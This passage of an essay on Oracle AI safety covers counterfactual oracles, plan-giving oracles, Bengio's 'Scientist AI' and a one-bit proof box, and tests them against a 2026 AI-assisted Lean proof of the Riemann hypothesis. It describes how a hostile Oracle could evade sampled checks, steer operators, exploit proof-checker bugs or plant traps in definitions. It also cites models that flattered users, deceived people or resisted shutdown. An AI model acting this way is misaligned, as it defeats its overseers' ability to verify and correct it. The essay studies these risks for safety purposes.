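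The list must contain no dangerous answer, and small safe lists do not always combine into a larger safe one. If people trust any message of up to 5 bits and need one of 1,024 possible answers, they might ask two Oracles for 5 bits each. Unless they can score the first half before requesting the second, the two Oracles could together produce a dangerous 10-bit message. A short list also does not fix the weakness in Alice's two-policy question, where each answer was harmless to read but following it could do damage.

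### What the reward leaves open

Armstrong and O'Rourke call their assumptions pessimistic. They treat the Oracle as arbitrarily intelligent and suppose that at least one possible message would get it released. But they also assume that it maximizes the reward its designers specified, which Yudkowsky does not take for granted. In the Arbital dialogue, Bob's first objection was that people may not know how to give an AI a stable goal of answering questions. A counterfactual oracle has no motive to manipulate anyone if its goal is *R*, but the formula doesn't provide a way to make *R* its goal.

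An AI trained on a reward will not necessarily pursue that reward in new situations. Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 by training an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a related point about answers, which it calls truthful if they match the world and honest if they report what the AI considers most probable. A capable agent that knows enough about its environment will be truthful whenever it is honest, but rewarding true answers does not necessarily produce an honest agent.

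The counterfactual design offers some protection against an Oracle with other goals. The Oracle must choose its answer before it knows whether anyone will read it, so an answer meant to steer people will sometimes land in the hidden sample, where the equipment will record an error. The operators would catch an Oracle that steered people often. But if they hid 1% of answers, an Oracle that waited for a single decisive question would have its answer read 99 times out of 100. Hiding more answers would improve the check but make the Oracle less useful.

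### Plans that nobody can check

People want more from an advanced AI than forecasts and choices from a list. They would also like to ask how to cure cancer, and the answer would be a plan. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a 2022 LessWrong post, paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth about an Oracle that answers such questions. Wentworth thinks that most plans that would work involve acquiring resources and power, and that most ways of doing so are bad for people. The danger comes from searching for a powerful plan, whether or not the AI carries it out. Reading the plans first would help only if people could recognize the bad ones.

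Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, added in the comments, under the username so8res, that a plan written in advance has to cover what to do after every possible result. If a research programme needs 20 experiments in sequence and each can come out in 10 ways, a complete plan has 10²⁰ branches. Soares compares this to asking a chess program, before the game, for all the moves it will play. The program cannot list a reply to everything the opponent might do, so it has to keep running during the game.

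Soares concludes that an Oracle given a hard enough task can produce only four kinds of output. It can report that it found no plan or that it ran out of memory and time, and either way it is useless. It can propose a plan that involves running some other reasoning system, which people would then have to make safe. Or it can ask for a stream of observations and return one instruction at a time, which people would follow without understanding. The Oracle would then in effect be acting in the world, and calling it an Oracle would provide no protection.

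Other commenters questioned how many tasks are this hard. Richard Korzekwa suggested that a short set of instructions might exploit regularities in one chess expert's play well enough to beat that expert once. Martin Randall tested a version of this idea for a hypothetical game against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, by choosing an opening with predictable replies. Based on how often Carlsen or other players had made each reply, the game had about a 20% chance of still following the plan after six moves. Soares accepted that some chess plans might be compressible in this way, but said one would still have to ask what kind of thinking had compressed them.

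Richard Ngo, whose debate with Yudkowsky had prompted the post, raised a broader objection. He replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a grandmaster at chess to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, yet it fails for chess, since chess programs win without seeking power, and Ngo guessed that it also fails for solving the Riemann hypothesis. Something more is needed to show that curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess. Soares had already granted that a cure might come from a vast amount of fast trial and error, but he said that no pivotal act he knew of, meaning an action that decisively improves humanity's long-term prospects, looked that easy. The four-way argument therefore holds for tasks that require constant adjustment to a complicated world, but nobody in the exchange established which tasks those are.

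Yudkowsky and Soares later made the point without relying on the size of plans. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, also called Alice. For the AI to produce technology beyond human ability through her, she must do many things she does not understand. The AI then has "arms and legs" that belong to Alice. They stress that the AI need not manipulate her, because she follows its instructions willingly.

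The argument is strong for an invention that nobody can inspect. It is weaker as the general rule the supplement draws from it, that letting an AI affect the world enough to be useful gives up the safety of the box. A person can use a price forecast, or a proof that a checker has accepted, without carrying out steps that only the AI understands. The supplement also argues that the question has become rather academic, because AI companies connect their systems to the internet and let them run code, and earn more by doing so.

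*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to study advice that its recipient cannot evaluate. A player would receive moves from a much stronger chess program without knowing whether it was meant to help the player win or lose. Researchers could then measure how likely the adviser must be to be friendly for its advice to be worth following. In the simplest example, a prize lies behind one of ten doors and only the adviser knows which. A random guess succeeds 10% of the time, so following an adviser that has a 20% chance of being friendly doubles the chance of success. This works because bad advice does no more harm than a wrong guess. Bad advice about a powerful technology could leave people far worse off than no advice, so they would need much more confidence in the adviser. The paper does not carry out the experiment,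 and it describes the Oracle approach as "only moderately promising".

### The case for stopping at Oracles

The commercial pressure that Yudkowsky and Soares describe was already a familiar objection. The essayist Gwern had argued in 2016 that even if someone built a safe Oracle, others would build agents because agents get more done. Steven Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019) replied that every safe design faces this problem, because there will always be a more powerful and less safe alternative. At some point people will have to agree not to build it, and Oracles might be a good place to stop. A rule that advanced AIs may only "output pixels onto a screen" is simple, and outside auditors would have some chance of verifying it, while a rule limiting an agent's impact would be vaguer. Turning an Oracle into an unrestricted agent might also take more work than removing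 an agent's restraints. If an Oracle were too weak, people could ask it how to build a better one.

Byrnes assumed that researchers would find a way to make Oracles honest and non-manipulative, so his post responds to Gwern but does not address Yudkowsky's main argument. A commenter objected that building an Oracle that is not secretly an agent seemed as hard as the rest of the problem. Another pointed out that people can formally control decisions but in practice approve whatever the machine recommends. In 2022 Byrnes added a note that the post has some errors and "is certainly not reflective of my current thinking".

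### Predictors without goals

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky could only discuss in the abstract whether a machine needs goals to answer questions well, but language models now provide evidence. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a fixed collection. Its predictions cannot change that text, so, like a counterfactual oracle's hidden answers, they cannot score better by influencing the world. Models with only this training can answer many questions, which counts against the 2008 claim that answering requires a goal of answering, at least for the kinds of questions that people have already written about.

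But such a model predicts what somebody would write, which may be false, and the writers had goals of their own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a model may pick up human drives such as self-preservation by imitation. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, which often rewards the model for answers that human evaluators prefer. This training makes the model more helpful, but also rewards it for its effect on people. Bengio and colleagues cite flattery of users as one result, and point to studies in which models deceived people or resisted being shut down. Because these models went through both stages, their behaviour does not show how much each stage contributed. It also does not show that goals were necessary, since developers chose the training that makes the most useful product.

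In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" meant to give good answers without either source of goals. In the 2026 paper's version, the system estimates how probable statements are, given a fixed body of data. If the data include an article that claims X, the system records that the author claimed X and treats the truth of X as a separate, unknown fact. People can then ask whether X is true, not only what someone would say about it. Training never rewards the system for what happens after anyone uses its predictions. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much the release would raise the risk of specified harms, and withholds the answer if the increase is too great.

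This addresses Bob's objection more directly than Armstrong and O'Rourke did, because it concerns what training will produce. The paper's main theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Among the predictors that random initialization could produce, *R* is the largest share that are dangerous at any given level of score on the training objective. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If, for illustration, *R* were one in a million and *C* were 10, the chance would be at most one in 100,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small, but they don't measure either. They reason that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm on many separate questions in a coordinated way, which is unlikely to happen by accident and which training does not reward.

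The argument is convincing if the errors are separate accidents, but less so if a single goal inside the system could produce all of them and if training favoured systems with goals because planning helped them predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a system would still have to show a rare pattern of errors. They acknowledge that some of its beliefs might never appear in the statements it can express. They specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but do not supply a finished method for it.

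For tasks that require action, the proposal adds ordinary program code that calls the predictor repeatedly and controls how its estimates are used. This is close to Soares's fourth case, in which an Oracle receives observations and returns one step at a time. People can at least inspect the code to see its goal, which they could not do with a goal hidden inside the AI. But the theorem covers only the predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built on it to other work.

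## Whether a safe proof oracle is useful: the 2016 verdict and the 2026 Riemann proof

The box at the end of the Arbital dialogue is much more restrictive than Armstrong's or Bengio's designs, since only one checked bit leaves it. Bob grants it might be safe but doubts anyone could do anything important with it. When Alice proposes asking it whether ZF can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, Bob replies, "how is that going to save the world, exactly?" A mathematician and an AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, so his question can now be considered alongside a real case.

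### What Bob means by "useless"

Arbital's *Safe but useless* compares the final design, the one-bit box, to scissors wrapped in foam rubber. Safety scissors that cut paper can still hurt someone who tries hard enough. Wrapping the blades makes them harmless, but then they no longer cut paper. They might still cut clay, but that doesn't defend the design unless somebody can name something very useful to do by cutting clay. The page adds that a rock would be an excellent mathematical model of an agent with maximum safety and minimum usefulness.

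Bob's standard of usefulness is the pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines this as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. It adds that by late 2021 researchers used the term for events that settle a win or make one far more likely. In its analogy, someone deals from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, but one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal".

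A device can therefore be useless in Bob's sense and still be well worth building. The page defends the strict definition because it rules out strained arguments. Someone who wants a grant to study unemployment among truck drivers could argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. Each link is possible, but almost any project would qualify under that kind of reasoning.

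Alice's defence of the box has the same structure. She says that it could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years, and Bob answers that this adds "one more thingy to a big pool". Mathematics can help with AI alignment, but alignment depends on many other things, and little mathematics concerns alignment. The page contrasts this with an AI that scans fifty researchers' brains and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that each does about 27 years of work a day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer have to hurry, and nobody else could supply anything similar.

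In the Arbital dialogue, Bob also says that MIRI's researchers almost never had an exact statement without knowing whether it followed from ZF, "except for maybe 7 days at a time". He estimates that if the box had been available from the beginning, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but his own would be "maybe a week or a month ahead", because most of MIRI's work was thinking up the theorems.

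This is one character's recollection of how people worked without such a box, and it probably understates the box's benefit. Researchers who expect a proof to take months have little reason to write down fifty speculative conjectures. They might do so if a machine could test them overnight, and they could then use the answers to decide which definitions to keep. But somebody would still have to find definitions that capture what people want from an AI, and the box doesn't help with that.

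Letting the AI propose the theorems would fill the gap, but it would reopen the rich output channel that Bob warned about. A checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the statement means what its readers think. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a small example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard's two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

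An expert spots that at a glance, but longer statements are harder to check. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases. If an untrusted AI used this form to supply a framework for building other AIs, the definitions could contain a trap even if every step of the proof was valid.

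The *Pivotal act* page lists proving the Riemann hypothesis among events that would not change the outcome, along with curing cancer ("good for you, but it didn't resolve the alignment problem") and making a billion dollars on the stock market. The page adds that MIRI would make the ZF oracle a high-priority line of research if a reader thought of a spectacularly clever use for it that put people on a direct path to winning.

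### The proof and its checking

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and came with no paper. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), a version the AI wrote in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty".

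The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For large enough *s*, this function is the sum of 1/*nˢ* over all positive whole numbers *n*, and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the real part of *s* is ½ at all the other zeros. If so, the number of primes below any given number stays close to a known estimate.

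Eight days before the release, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in the checker. The first question matters in practice. OpenAI had released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October, and of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result.

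*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answered all four questions for Alpöge's proof within a day. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the file matched Mathlib's statement, and several checkers by different programmers accepted the proof. The checkers worked on the exported file, which was inert, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

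Andrew Sutherland (2026) of MIT logged some of the details in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The library has 175,187 files and five main theorems, including the analogous result for a wider family called Dirichlet *L*-functions. Alpöge's search with Claude had taken months, but one checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another took just over three minutes on 64.

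That speed is the advantage Alice hoped a proof checker would offer. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo containing a human-written proof of the generalized hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours of its release.

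### How the event differed from Alice's box

People chose the theorem in both cases, and in 2026 they had also written its formal statement beforehand. But the 2026 search was very different from the one in the dialogue. Alpöge started it in a simpler setting and steered it towards another where it seemed he could combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that he considers crucial, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A boxed AI that could return only a single bit could not have made that suggestion, and Alpöge could not have redirected it.

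Alice's box would have released a single 1. Sutherland's exported proof is 7.7 gigabytes when compressed, or about 62 billion bits. The mathematics determines most of those bits, but a proof's author still has enormous freedom in choosing the rest. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Michael Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that its five theorem statements are identical to the original ones and that six checkers accepted it. A checker returns the same 1 for both versions. The author's freedom to choose between such versions is probably why Alice's design includes thermite.

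Sutherland offers the 2026 proof for download, and mathematicians are trying to understand it. Rubinstein has used three companies' AI models to draft a 265-page guide, which so far reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and proves none of them outright. If the proof had been destroyed and only the yes-or-no bit kept, that bit would still have had some value, because many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis and a trustworthy "yes" would make them unconditional. But any new ideas in the proof would have been lost.

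Alice's literal question also remains technically open. Lean's logic is a type theory rather than ZF, and its standard axioms include a form of the axiom of choice, which ZF lacks. Lean also allows larger collections than ZF can prove to exist. A sound Lean proof establishes that the hypothesis is true, but someone would have to check which of these resources the proof needs before concluding that ZF can prove it.

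### What trust in the checker rests on

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about repeatedly halving a number or tripling it and adding one. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the disproof exploited a programming error in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, because of an unrelated error that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction three days after Kumar published it, and Lean's developers had a repair ready an hour after the bug was reported.

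In Alice's box, a flaw like this would be worse than getting no answer. A contradiction proves every sentence, so the AI could obtain a 1 for any theorem it chose, true or false. Gopinathan found the cause by studying the published proof, but in the dialogue's design the thermite would have destroyed the evidence and left the operators with a false "yes".

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on the blog Machine Logic, Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, doubted the value of a second proof checker. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed, and compared storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that breaks down too. Two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.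 A second checker is thus worth having if it is up to date. Paulson also prefers a kernel that assumes very little and derives everything else, as set theory allows. That point still stands, and it supports Alice's choice of ZF over something richer.

Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with a proof of their reliability. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes one, con-leche, with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. If the set theory is consistent, this proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not mistakes in the compiler that turns it into a working program. A translation of the checker into another programming language, with a different compiler, reduces that risk.

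Claude wrote con-leche and proved it correct under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to check the Riemann proof. This is reasonable for a model that nobody suspects of sabotage, and others can repeat the checks from the published files. If an AI might be hostile, its operators would need a checker that it had no part in writing. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI try to exploit errors in Lean without being asked, and he regards the worry as theoretical so far. But Bob's argument is about an AI able to find such errors and motivated to use them.

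Putting several checkers in the box and releasing a 1 only if all of them accept would help, but it could also produce a false "no". The versions of con-leche and its translation that came with Lean in November could not process one construction in the Riemann proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. A sealed archive would work better than thermite here, because operators could run improved checkers on an old proof without reading it.

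A mathematical oracle can also cause problems as part of a larger system. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, consider computer algebra systems, which calculate answers without proving them. One such system returns *x* = 1 as the solution of an equation whose left side is undefined at 1, because it simplifies the expression before solving it. Sarma and Hay warn that a more general AI could exploit such weaknesses to give its users answers that are difficult to verify. They recommend building proof checkers for the combined system, since a checker for one component does not cover errors introduced by another.

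### The verdict after the proof

Bob was right about the example Alice chose. The Riemann hypothesis is proved, and the proof has not given anyone a way to stop a hostile superintelligence or to give an AI the goals its designers intend. He was also right that parts of mathematics could jump ahead by decades. TechSpot notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had predicted that people and AI together might settle the hypothesis by 2050. But the Riemann hypothesis was always an easy example for Bob, since even a believer in the box would not expect a fact about prime numbers to make AI safe. The harder test is a field where people know which theorems they want and where those theorems matter for security.

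Software is such a field. A talk on the Lean website in June 2026 describes how a general-purpose AI, working on its own, converted the widely used compression library zlib from C to Lean and proved it correct. The theorem is that decompressing the compressed data gives back the original, for every compression level and every input up to a chosen size. The same talk describes a project to verify the messaging protocol Signal. In another case, Ilya Sergey, with help from Claude, verified a safety check in a language for smart contracts in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

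Bob's complaint that the theorems are the hard part is weaker here, because an engineer can often state what a program should do. If people wrote the program, Alice's box would work unchanged, and a 1 would mean that the program meets its specification. In the zlib case the AI also wrote the Lean program, so anyone who wanted to use the program would have to let it out of the box. The theorem constrains what the program returns but not how long it takes, and an untrusted author could exploit whatever the specification omits.

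Sarma and Hay suggested that mathematical oracles might help prove that other components of an AI work correctly. A verified component that isolates or monitors an AI would be more relevant to Bob's concerns than a verified compression library. It would still not be the decisive use that Arbital's page requires, because a hostile AI can run on bug-free software.

People disagree about whether a decisive use is the right thing to ask for. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch (2022) argues that humanity may need a large change of course but should not seek it through one act by one institution. In his view, a laboratory that plans to disable everyone else's hardware frightens its rivals into rushing to act first, and has to recruit people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. He would prefer that many companies and states each make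 part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a distributed network of devices shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI.

AI that proves software correct could supply part of that security, so work that Bob would dismiss as one more input to a pool could count as part of what Critch calls a pivotal process. Replying in the comments, Yudkowsky asks whether "way more secure" means that superhuman AIs have rewritten every system to be formally unhackable, even through attacks on the hardware. He also asks who would control the devices, and what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He says he used the phrase "burn all GPUs" (the chips AI runs on) to be frank that such plans are frightening, and that a vague plan only sounds less frightening.

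Critch does not claim that a weak and safe AI could do the job alone. He quotes Yudkowsky's argument that no such "pivotal weak act" exists and calls the point important. But his view gives more credit to a partial contribution, so supporters of a proof oracle would no longer have to show that it could do the whole job. They would have to say which other institutions would do the rest, and why those institutions would act in time.
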